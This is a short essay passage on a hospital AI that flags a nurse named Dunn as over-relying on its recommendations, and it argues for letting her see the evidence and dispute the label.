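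Reliance is harder to correct this way, because Dunn may not know how much she over-relies. In the confidence-training experiment, the people with the worst calibration gave their own confidence the best ratings. If nurses could simply delete the label, those who most needed help might be the first to do so. But without a way to challenge it, Dunn could be left for years with a label based on one bad night.

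A better design would show her the evidence, which is that she followed two false recommendations at four in the morning from a version of the AI that the hospital no longer uses. She could correct the facts herself. If she disputed the conclusion, the system could suspend the label and collect new results with the ordinary display, a trial that is necessary anyway to check the system's estimate.
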